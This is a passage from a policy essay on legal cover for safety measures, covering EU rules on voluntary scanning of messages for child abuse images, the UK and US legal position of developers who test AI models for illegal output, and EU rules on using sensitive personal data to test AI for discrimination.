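Police and children's organisations argued that the lapse would lead to fewer investigations. On the day of the March vote, Catherine de Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, warned of the consequences, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* (2026) reported that a coalition of 247 children's rights organisations condemned the failure to act. In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the centre-right EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, called the result an unprecedented blind spot.

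Their most quoted figure, which appears in EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, is that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with reports from online companies. It shows how heavily the police rely on companies, but it overstates what was at stake in April, because 80% is a maximum and companies also report material from public posts and file storage, which they can search without this derogation. Four of the largest companies had also said they would carry on. France's statement in July that alerts could "resume" suggests that some reporting had stopped, but the fall was probably smaller than in 2020.

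More than 800 scientists signed an open letter in March saying that current systems cannot reliably detect known or new abuse images across hundreds of millions of users, according to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026). TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes another letter, from December, in which more than 600 scientists argued that commonly used hashing software is less precise than its makers say and easy to evade. They wrote that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with error rates "below a few percent". TechRadar reports that the IWF's technology chief, Dan Sexton, has dismissed such objections as misconceptions about how detection works.

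The two sides often quote figures that measure different things. The Commission's impact assessment for the permanent law put the false alarm rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hashing tool, at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Germany's federal police found that nearly half of the reports they received in 2024 involved nothing criminal under German law. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of the images scanned and the second is a share of the reports made.

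The example below shows how much the two measures can differ. It assumes that a service scans 100 million images a day, one in a million is illegal, and the software catches 90% of the illegal ones. If p is the share of images that are illegal, s is the share of illegal images that the software catches, and f is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

| False alarm rate | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
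| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90 | 2 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in a million | 90 | 100 | About half |
| 1 in 50 billion | 90 | One every 500 days | Nearly all |

If the Commission's figure is even roughly right, mistaken matches cannot explain the German result. More likely, many of the reports came from less accurate classifiers, or concerned images that are lawful in Germany but that a company or an American database treats as abuse. The scientists' "few percent" corresponds to the top row, and no company could run a system with that error rate. The company would have to raise the threshold for an alarm, and would then miss more abuse.

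The required human check protects people from false accusations, but it also means that a stranger at the company has to look at an innocent family photograph when a classifier flags one. Hash-matching against a clean database rarely flags innocent images, which is a good reason to treat known images differently from new ones. An attempt in Parliament to do this fell 15 votes short in July.

Companies have had to report their error rates since 2021, but people still disagree about whether mass scanning is proportionate. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, said the Commission's own assessment gave no clear answer. The 2026 regulation requires companies to use a standard form for their reports, which should at least make them comparable.

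### Who bears the cost

The main privacy objection, raised by Sippel and EDRi, is that scanning searches the messages of people whom nobody suspects. Better software would not answer this objection, because even a perfect detector would search those messages. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and that it is not justified merely because companies were doing it before the law changed.

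The scanning is voluntary only for the company. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German bar association, argued in December that mass surveillance does not become compatible with the rule of law just because it is voluntary for the service provider. Users get a notice, and those who object can move to an encrypted app, but someone who writes to a Gmail address has not necessarily agreed to anything with Google. The preamble points out that abused children also need privacy when they write to a lawyer or a trusted adult.

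Italy raised a different concern in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It opposed letting private companies, most of them from outside Europe, carry out mass scanning. Police who wanted to search everyone's letters would need a law and probably a judge's approval, but a company that scans messages voluntarily needs only the derogation, and it then passes what it finds to the police.

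Children's groups reply that victims never agreed to have their images shared. The images can circulate for years, and each new viewer harms the victims again. On that view, a ban on scanning also harms people who did not choose it, and harms them much more than an automated check of a holiday photograph harms its owner. This argument is persuasive for known images, because searching for them reveals almost nothing about anyone else. It is weaker for grooming, because the software has to analyse ordinary conversations and makes more mistakes.

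An equivalence test could not resolve this. It worked for Groendyke's lamps because the possible harm and the possible benefit were both rear-end crashes, which the regulator could in principle count. With scanning, nobody can say how many searched messages equal one rescued child. EU law instead requires that an interference with a right be necessary and proportionate to its aim. That is the right test, but it leaves a great deal to judgment, and Parliament and the Council have reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

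### What the expiry date did

The sunset clause gave Parliament a say it would not otherwise have had. If the 2021 derogation had been permanent, members who disliked untargeted scanning would have had to wait for the Commission to propose a change, because Parliament cannot introduce EU laws. Because the derogation was about to end, the Council needed Parliament's consent, or at least needed fewer than 360 members to vote against. This leverage led to the exclusion of encrypted messages.

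A time limit also makes it easier for governments to agree to measures they dislike. Italy voted to restore a system it strongly opposed, calling it an exceptional measure. France accepted an encryption clause it regretted so that alerts could resume. The Council said that accepting the clause did not commit it in the talks on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

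But an expiry date also helps whichever side prefers what happens without a deal. In March, deadlock meant no scanning, so opponents of scanning had little reason to compromise. In July, after the procedure changed, deadlock meant scanning on the Council's terms. Both outcomes differed from the one that 458 members had voted for.

The legislators could have avoided the gap by letting a narrower permission, such as one for known images only, continue for another year if talks failed. They could also have made the derogation last until the permanent law took effect, but that would have removed the pressure to finish that law.

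FMCSA backdated its renewals when Groendyke's exemption ran out, but the EU's 2026 regulation does not retroactively permit scanning done between 4 April and 30 July. Under the regulation, companies already using a technology without having completed the required consultation with a data protection authority could continue using it for up to eight months, provided they began the consultation within one month and cooperated. The text does not make this conditional on whether they had used it during the lapse.

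The new timetable again leaves little time to agree an extension. Companies must publish their first reports by the end of January 2027, and member states must publish figures on children identified and offenders convicted by the end of July. The Commission's review, which must consider whether the derogation is proportionate, is due at the end of January 2028, 18 months after the regulation took effect and nine weeks before the derogation expires. The last request for an extension was made 15 weeks before the expiry date and failed.

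A permanent law would make the date irrelevant, but EU governments and Parliament are still far apart. Talks on 29 September ended without agreement on scanning private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. By late November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

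## Testing AI models for illegal images

The EU derogation lets companies search users' messages for child abuse images, but it does not help a developer test whether its own AI model can produce them. If a test shows that the model can, the developer may have created an illegal image.

According to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026), it is a crime in the UK to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made by AI. The law has no general exception for product testing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explained that testers could commit an offence even if they produced an image by accident. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced "significant legal risk", so they could not tell when their safeguards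 failed or check that a repair had worked.

A few defences exist, but they were not designed for developers. For example, a new offence of possessing an AI model built to make abuse images has a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this in court after prosecutors had charged it, and few companies would start a testing programme if they had to rely on that defence.

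### The UK's testing defence

The UK government announced its solution on 12 November 2025 in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. It stressed that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many images. The number of AI images and videos fell between those periods, from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them were in the most severe category. The government's later factsheet reports 3,443 AI videos for the whole of 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before.

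None of these figures shows how many images came from mainstream models, the ones developers would test. According to the factsheet, offenders take off-the-shelf models and train them further on abuse images. Tests before release cannot fully show developers how an altered copy will behave, so testing should be most useful when the model stays on the developer's own servers.

The resulting law is in sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover.

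The Act does not specify who may be authorised. The government's announcement names AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Its memorandum says ministers could also authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. University researchers could qualify too, since nothing in section 111 excludes them.

The definition of testing covers investigating whether somebody has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as a charity might do with a model that offenders are trading. It also covers finding out whether a technology could be used to create such material, which the developer of a general-purpose model would want to know. The definition includes activities "in connection with" testing, so it could cover storing the results.

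The power in the original bill covered only child abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened it to include extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming. The table summarises the list for England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

| Material | What an authorised tester could have a defence for |
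| --- | --- |
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images | Making, sharing or possessing them |
| Other prohibited images of children | Possessing them |
| AI models made or adapted to produce child abuse images | Making, possessing or supplying them |
| Guidance on abusing children | Possessing it |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |
| Pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | Possessing or publishing them |
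| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them, creating fake ones or asking somebody to create them |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing it or sending it over a public network |

The list already seems to have a gap. Sections 106 and 107 of the same Act create offences for pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with a person who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Both can apply to images that only look real, but neither is on the list. A tester could use the separate defence of having a legitimate reason to possess the image, but would again have to persuade a court. Ministers can add offences by regulation, a power the Home Office wanted partly in case Parliament forgot to update the list. Neither offence was in force in late August 2026, so there is still time to add them before they take effect.

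### Conditions, penalties and Parliament's role

The regulations will contain most of the scheme's detail. They may attach conditions to every authorisation or let the Secretary of State set them case by case. They may also allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. The government promised to bring together a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks of illegal material and to protect testers' wellbeing.

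The regulations may make it a crime to breach a condition, but the maximum penalty is a fine. Possessing an AI model built to make abuse images carries up to five years in prison. The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaches a condition also loses the defence, and the regulations should make clear that a serious breach removes it. Otherwise a company that carelessly let abuse images leak might face only a fine.

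Section 252 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations in draft. The Home Office said in its memorandum that this was needed because the regulations would create a defence to serious offences that Parliament itself had enacted, and could create new crimes. Changes to the list of offences need the same approval because a minister would be rewriting part of an Act.

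Individual authorisations do not go to Parliament. The Home Office described them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and wanted to issue them quickly, so that a change of personnel did not interrupt testing. This is sensible, because Parliament would be a poor judge of one laboratory's security arrangements. But the Act does not require ministers to publish the names of authorised testers or the reasons for choosing them. US workplace regulators publish every variance they grant, and the UK could do the same without revealing anything useful to offenders.

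Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. But they only give ministers the power to create a defence, and ministers do not appear to have made any regulations. A British developer that tests its model for child abuse images therefore has no more protection today than before the Act.

Its position is worse in one respect. Since the same day, section 250 has made a company guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, so an executive who orders an unauthorised test could now expose the company to conviction as well.

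The offence of making or possessing an image-generating model was not in force in late August. Ministers ought to make the testing regulations before they bring the offence into force. Otherwise, a charity that examines such a model will have to rely on the defence for investigating crime.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Child protection groups welcomed the defence but wanted more. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to use the new provision. The BBC reported her remarks in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, which MyJoyOnline reprinted.

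In November 2025, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, made her first attempt in the House of Lords to create a duty of this kind. Her proposal, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), would have required online services, including AI models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create child abuse images, and to agree with a regulator on how to reduce that risk.

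She brought back a stricter version on 2 March 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026). A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on measures to reduce it. Services covered by the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful internet content, would have reported to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Others would have reported to the National Crime Agency, which could have fined them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

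Kidron accepted that companies needed protection from prosecution when they tested, but she objected that the government's measure was "permission, not obligation". She pointed to Grok, a chatbot recently used to make sexual images of real people. By one campaign group's count, at least 23,000 of the images featured children. Kidron said Ofcom had found that it could act only against X, the social network where the images had spread, and not against Grok itself.

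Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a legal duty to assess the risk would make it much easier for parents to sue a company that had ignored it. Liability may also explain why some companies will not test voluntarily, since a test that finds a fault creates a record that a claimant could later use, while a company that never tests can say it did not know.

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the duty was unnecessary. According to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), he argued that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. In November he had also warned that it would place unmanageable burdens on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency. The Conservative front bench supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did them superficially.

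The peers rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

The objections to the drafting had some merit. Almost any general-purpose image model carries some risk of misuse, so an honest provider would nearly always have had to report a risk, and the agencies would have received many reports of little use. The amendment also required companies to assess risk, which they could have done on paper without testing anything, and those that checked less thoroughly would have had less to report. A better duty would have set a minimum standard of testing and required companies to report the results whether or not they found a fault.

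But Kidron was right that permission has limits. The developers that apply for authorisation will probably be those that already take the problem seriously. Groendyke's exemption let a careful haulier use a better lamp, and it did not matter much if other hauliers kept their old ones. With AI models, offenders can move to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so the benefit of voluntary testing depends heavily on the safeguards at companies that don't test.

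Parliament would also have needed to create a defence if it had required developers to test their models for illegal images. Without one, developers would have had to break one law to obey the other.

The government can still compel firms in another way. On the day of the vote, it tabled an amendment that became section 248, which lets ministers extend Online Safety Act duties to AI services by regulation. Kidron said officials had told her it would cover only chatbots, but the enacted wording applies to any internet service that can generate AI content. It may not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because these are not obviously internet services. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already put draft regulations before it.

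### The United States

American developers, which include most of the leading AI companies, face a similar problem. Authorisation under the UK defence would not protect their staff in California from US prosecution, so to rely on it they would have to do the work in Britain and keep the results there.

US federal law bans child abuse images of real children and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. A separate obscenity law covers some images of children who do not exist. People charged with possession have a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This helps someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is little use to a company that expects its tests to produce illegal images from time to time. The defence also does not apply to charges of producing images.

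Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argued in a January 2026 *New York Times* essay that the threat of prosecution discourages companies from testing their models properly, and that Congress should create a federal safe harbour for those that test responsibly. OpenAI has also asked for legal protection for good-faith testing.

Without that protection, developers test with lawful material. For example, they may check whether a model refuses to make sexual images of adults and infer how it would treat a request involving children. This inference is weak because a model might handle the two kinds of request differently. The check also reveals almost nothing about a model whose developer allows adult content on purpose, and it can't confirm that a repair to the child safety filter has worked.

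Prosecutors would probably not charge a large company for trying to make its product safer, and EU regulators seem to have taken a similar approach when Google and Microsoft went on scanning messages without legal cover. But those companies risked a privacy complaint, whereas an employee who makes abuse images risks prison and a lasting criminal record. A company's lawyers can reasonably refuse to let staff take that risk, even if it is small.

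In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a narrower form of protection, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and limit their liability for doing so. Removing these images should make a model less likely to produce similar ones, but the bill would not protect a developer that tests whether the finished model can produce them.

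Most states have passed their own bans on AI-generated abuse images, so a federal safe harbour would give firms little protection unless it also stopped state prosecutions. Congress has let truck operators' federal exemptions override conflicting state rules, but doing the same in criminal law would be a much bigger step because criminal law is mainly the states' responsibility.

### Keeping offenders out of a safe harbour

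The main argument against a safe harbour is that offenders would use it. Someone caught with thousands of AI-generated abuse images could say he was testing a model. If the law protected anyone who acted in good faith, a court would have to decide what he had intended, and prosecutors might drop some cases rather than argue about intent.

The UK approach largely avoids this, because a defendant needs to have had an authorisation when he made the images and cannot invent one after his arrest. In the Lords, the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Conditions on storage, access and deletion would also limit what a dishonest employee of an authorised company could do, although no licensing system can rule out such abuse.

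A large developer can afford the fees and secure premises that authorisation requires, but outsiders such as university teams and small charities may not be able to. Outsiders sometimes find what developers have missed. Kidron told the Lords in November that researchers at Stanford had discovered child abuse material in the data used to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. If ministers authorise only developers and one or two charities, the companies will largely be checking their own work.

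Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring testers to register with the Justice Department and file a plan before starting, and then protecting those who kept to their plan. That would be quicker than individual approval and would still stop an offender from claiming to be a tester after being arrested. The department would need the power to refuse or remove people, since offenders could otherwise register too.

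Prior authorisation is worth the delay for material this harmful. The case for requiring it is weaker when red-teamers look for other problems, such as biased answers or security flaws, because those tests rarely produce anything illegal to possess. In those fields, American policy has relied mostly on testers' good faith.

### Earlier protection for security researchers

The oldest of the recent American precedents concerns hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers, which can include looking for security flaws in order to report them. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must be trying to test or fix a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make people safer. Calling the work research does not protect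 someone who, for example, finds flaws in order to extort money from the owners.

This is enforcement discretion, so it does not bind state prosecutors or stop the owner of the computer from suing. It also applies only to the hacking statute, so it does not protect somebody who makes an illegal image while testing an AI model.

AI researchers then sought a firmer exemption from copyright law, which forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The exemption would let them bypass these locks to study bias and other harmful output. The Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Justice Department's computer crime lawyers supported the idea.

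The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office recognised the value of the research, but concluded that the applicants had not shown that the ban on bypassing locks was preventing it. The obstacles they described were mostly companies' terms of service and the risk of losing their accounts, which a copyright exemption could not remove. An exemption helps only if it covers the rule that is blocking the work. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

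Longpre and colleagues had addressed those obstacles earlier that year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue independent researchers who followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for breaking terms of service that forbid attempts to produce harmful output. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access to a model can no longer study it.

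A company can make these promises without waiting for a legislature. In 2025 several of the authors developed the idea by proposing standard reports of AI flaws and a centre to pass them on to the affected developers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

A company can waive its right to sue a researcher who gets its model to produce an abuse image, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from charging that researcher or the company's own staff.

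## Using sensitive personal data to test AI for discrimination

Testing a model for discrimination requires information that EU law restricts, though unlike testing for illegal images, it creates nothing that is a crime to possess. To find out whether a system treats Muslims or disabled people worse than others, a developer has to know which of the people the system assesses are Muslim or disabled. Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, forbids companies from collecting or using this information unless one of ten exceptions applies.

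The ban covers data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). It also covers genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. These are all "special categories" under the GDPR, though most people call them sensitive data.

The list of sensitive data only partly matches the grounds covered by discrimination law. EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds, four of which (disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation) are also sensitive data. Age and gender are not, so a developer can look for bias against women or older people under the ordinary data protection rules. The ban therefore makes some kinds of discrimination much harder to detect than others.

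### Why error rates need group labels

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government body pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses an AI system to pick out students who may have lied about their address. The system considers only a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home, but any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, meaning that it correlates with ethnicity closely enough to have a similar effect. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent this kind of discrimination, and makes it harder to find.

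Suppose the system assesses 1,000 honest students, 800 from an ethnic majority and 200 from a minority, and wrongly flags 100 of them. The table shows three ways these errors could be divided between the two groups (all figures are invented).

| Who bears the errors | Majority students wrongly flagged (of 800) | Minority students wrongly flagged (of 200) | All students wrongly flagged (of 1,000) |
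| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups equally | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Mostly the minority | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Only the minority | 0 (0%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (10%) |

A developer without group labels sees only the last column, which is the same in every row. If m is the minority's share of honest students, and a and b are the error rates for the majority and the minority, the overall error rate is (1 − m)a + mb. The developer knows the overall rate and might be able to estimate m, but can't find both a and b from one equation.

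Some methods look for discrimination without using data on sensitive traits such as ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an unsupervised tool that finds clusters of people whom a system treats differently from others. Auditors can use these clusters to decide what to investigate. But if the tool finds a cluster of young vocational students who live near their parents, someone still needs ethnicity data to find out whether ethnicity explains the result.

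A developer could also guess ethnicity from names or postcodes. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, the guesses misclassify 10% of majority students as minority and 30% of minority students as majority, regardless of whether the system flagged them. The measured error rates would be about 7% and 21% instead of 5% and 30%, so the gap would look little more than half its real size. The guesses would probably count as sensitive data too, so the same legal problem would arise.

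### The permission for high-risk systems

The GDPR lets organisations use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, but van Bekkum points out that they often cannot obtain valid consent. A student who needs a grant, for example, may not feel free to refuse. Several other exceptions depend on a separate national or EU law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed bias testing.

The EU's AI Act, passed in June 2024, supplied such a law in Article 10(5). It applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers are the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service. Article 10 requires them to look for and take measures against biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(5) let them use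 sensitive data where this was "strictly necessary" for that work. Without it, the Act would have required tests that the GDPR largely prevented.

A provider also had to meet six conditions. They now appear, almost unchanged, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the current text.

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| No adequate substitute | Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively |
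| Limits on re-use | The developer sets technical limits on re-use and protects the data with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes |
| Access controls | Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access |
| No onward transfer | No other party receives the data or gains access to it |
| Deletion | The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
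| Written reasons | The developer records why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the conditions into questions for developers of hiring software, such as whether they keep access logs and whether outsiders can reach the data in their cloud storage.

The ban on transfers is the most awkward condition. Read literally, it stops a developer from giving the data to an independent auditor, whose findings the public would have more reason to trust than the developer's own. An auditor who worked inside the developer's systems might count as an authorised person, but the article is unclear on this.

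Meeting the condition on substitutes is hard to prove. Synthetic data reveal a bias only if they reproduce the real relationships between ethnicity and the other variables, and a developer can check that only against real data. Van Bekkum makes a similar point about software that generates proxy labels.

Deleting the data protects people, but a developer that retrains its model a year later may introduce a new bias and have to collect the data again.

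It is also unclear how much data is strictly necessary, because that depends on how small a bias is worth finding, which the Act does not specify. In the student example, labels for a few dozen honest students in each group would usually reveal a gap between rates of 5% and 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need labels for about 3,800 honest students in each group.

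### Extending the permission to voluntary testers

Article 10(5) allowed developers to use sensitive personal data to test for bias only if they were required to test. A company whose system was not high-risk had no duty to look for discrimination, and if it chose to look anyway, the GDPR still restricted its use of such data. The same was true of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, such as a bank that buys scoring software.

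The European Commission proposed to change this on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. A new Article 4a would replace Article 10(5) and extend the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It would also lower the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk providers, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The Commission called the package's amendments technical and prepared no impact assessment. Even with safeguards, a change that would have let any AI company in the EU hold data on people's religion or health is hardly technical.

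Two data protection bodies replied in January 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that uncorrected bias may harm more people than the test does.

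But they wanted the strict test restored for everyone. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". They also asked for examples, since the Commission had given none, and complained that the draft didn't make clear whether those newly covered by the permission had to test for bias or were only allowed to.

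The European Parliament also proposed stricter conditions than the Commission, according to Mandarà and Gogni's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

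| | Article 10(5) (2024) | Commission's proposal (November 2025) | Article 4a (July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
| Test for high-risk providers | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for everyone else | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to cause certain harms |
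| Do the newcomers have a duty to test? | Not applicable | Unclear | No |

The harms in the third row are those that providers of high-risk systems already had to look for. The new article especially emphasizes systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. If the grants body investigates only the students its system flags, for example, it will find fraud only among them, and a system trained on those results will flag similar students again.

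The data protection bodies got most of what they wanted. The legislators restored the strict test, stated that the newcomers have no duty to test, and gave a scoring tool for public permit or licence applications as an example of a system that could justify using sensitive data. They did not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious", but the reference to "likely" harm to fundamental rights has some of the same effect.

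The word "strictly" may matter less than the argument over it suggests, because even the Commission's draft kept the hardest part of any necessity test, the condition that no other data would do. The stricter wording probably has more effect on how much data a developer can use. It gives an authority firmer grounds to object if a developer labels 100,000 people when a sample of 8,000 would have been enough.

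### Permission before the duty

Article 10(5) never took effect, because the new regulation deleted it six days before it was due to apply on 2 August 2026. The regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The legislators moved the permission from Article 10, whose requirements are postponed until December 2027, to a part of the AI Act that already applies, so that providers could start testing for bias before they had to. Until that date, any developer who uses the permission is doing more than Article 10 requires.

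A developer doesn't have to apply for this permission, unlike the authorised testers in the UK's scheme for illegal images. It decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and writes down its reasons. This is quick, which suits small companies that could not wait a year for a regulator. But the developer bears the risk of being wrong, because the rest of the GDPR still applies and a data protection authority can later disagree.

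### Hidden discrimination against a licence to collect

Those who want wider access to sensitive data argue that withholding it from developers protects nobody. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that removing sensitive attributes does not eliminate bias, and that researchers see the shortage of data caused by regulation as an obstacle to fair AI. The student example supports their argument. In its second row, the minority's error rate is six times the majority's, and a developer who obeys the ban cannot detect the difference.

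Companies also have a practical interest in such tests. The maker of a medical AI system needs health data to find out whether the system works worse for patients with a particular condition. The law firm Arnold & Porter told drug and device makers in *EU Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's proposal could give them a clearer legal basis for these tests, but that authorities would probably read it narrowly and examine its use closely.

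The EDPB and EDPS warned of "potential abuse" if legislators did not clearly limit the permission. The safeguards leave much to the discretion of the company that wants the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that the original Article 10(5) invites self-serving and inconsistent readings because it lets providers interpret vague terms. A company could, for example, collect ethnicity data for a bias test and keep it longer than necessary. A leaked file of students' religion or sexual orientation could also do lasting damage, even if the company deleted the original.

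As with message scanning, people may never have agreed to let a company use their data. But the intrusion is easier to justify here, because the test is meant to protect the groups they belong to.

The wider political setting adds to the suspicion. The Commission proposed Article 4a alongside a separate package on data and privacy, which, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was still going through the legislature when the AI amendments passed. Rudl, in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026), summed up the governments' October position on that package as more AI training and less data protection. Article 4a itself is much closer to a narrow testing permission than to a general licence. It does not permit training on sensitive data for general purposes, and its final text is stricter than the Commission's draft.

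A stronger objection is that developers may not need to hold the labels. Where a national statistics office already has data on ethnicity, a developer could send it a list of people and the decisions made about them, and the office could return only the error rate for each group. That would fill in the missing columns of the table without showing the developer anybody's ethnicity. This arrangement would need its own legal basis and would not work in countries that don't record ethnicity. Where it is available, though, a developer would struggle to show that it was strictly necessary to collect the labels itself.

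### Whether developers use it

There seem to be no public figures on how many developers have used Article 4a, which is not surprising after little more than four months. Nobody can have relied on Article 10(5), because it never applied.

Providers also have to obtain the sensitive data they are permitted to use. Van Bekkum thought it unclear whether they would manage to do this in practice by asking people directly, running donation campaigns or inferring the data from proxies. People who fear discrimination have good reason not to tell a company their ethnicity or religion, and if they refuse more often than others, the sample will be unrepresentative.

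Legal uncertainty may also discourage developers. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* cites doubts about how the AI Act and the GDPR interact as a reason to develop methods that need no demographic data. The EDPB and the Commission promised joint guidelines on this interaction for 2026.

Without further measures, better evidence may not become available, because Article 4a, unlike the permission to scan messages, has no expiry date and requires no public reports. Developers need only keep internal records, which an authority will normally see only if it asks. A short notice to the national data protection authority at the start of each test would take developers little effort and would show whether they were using the permission and for what.

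## Competition law and agreements to exceed the legal minimum

Competition law does not interfere when a firm decides for itself how careful to be, as a developer does when it tests its own model for bias and as Groendyke did when it fitted its lamps. The law becomes an obstacle when a firm will take a precaution only if its rivals do too, usually because the precaution is expensive and customers would switch to a rival that skipped it. The firms could agree to all take the precaution, but their agreement may be an illegal cartel.

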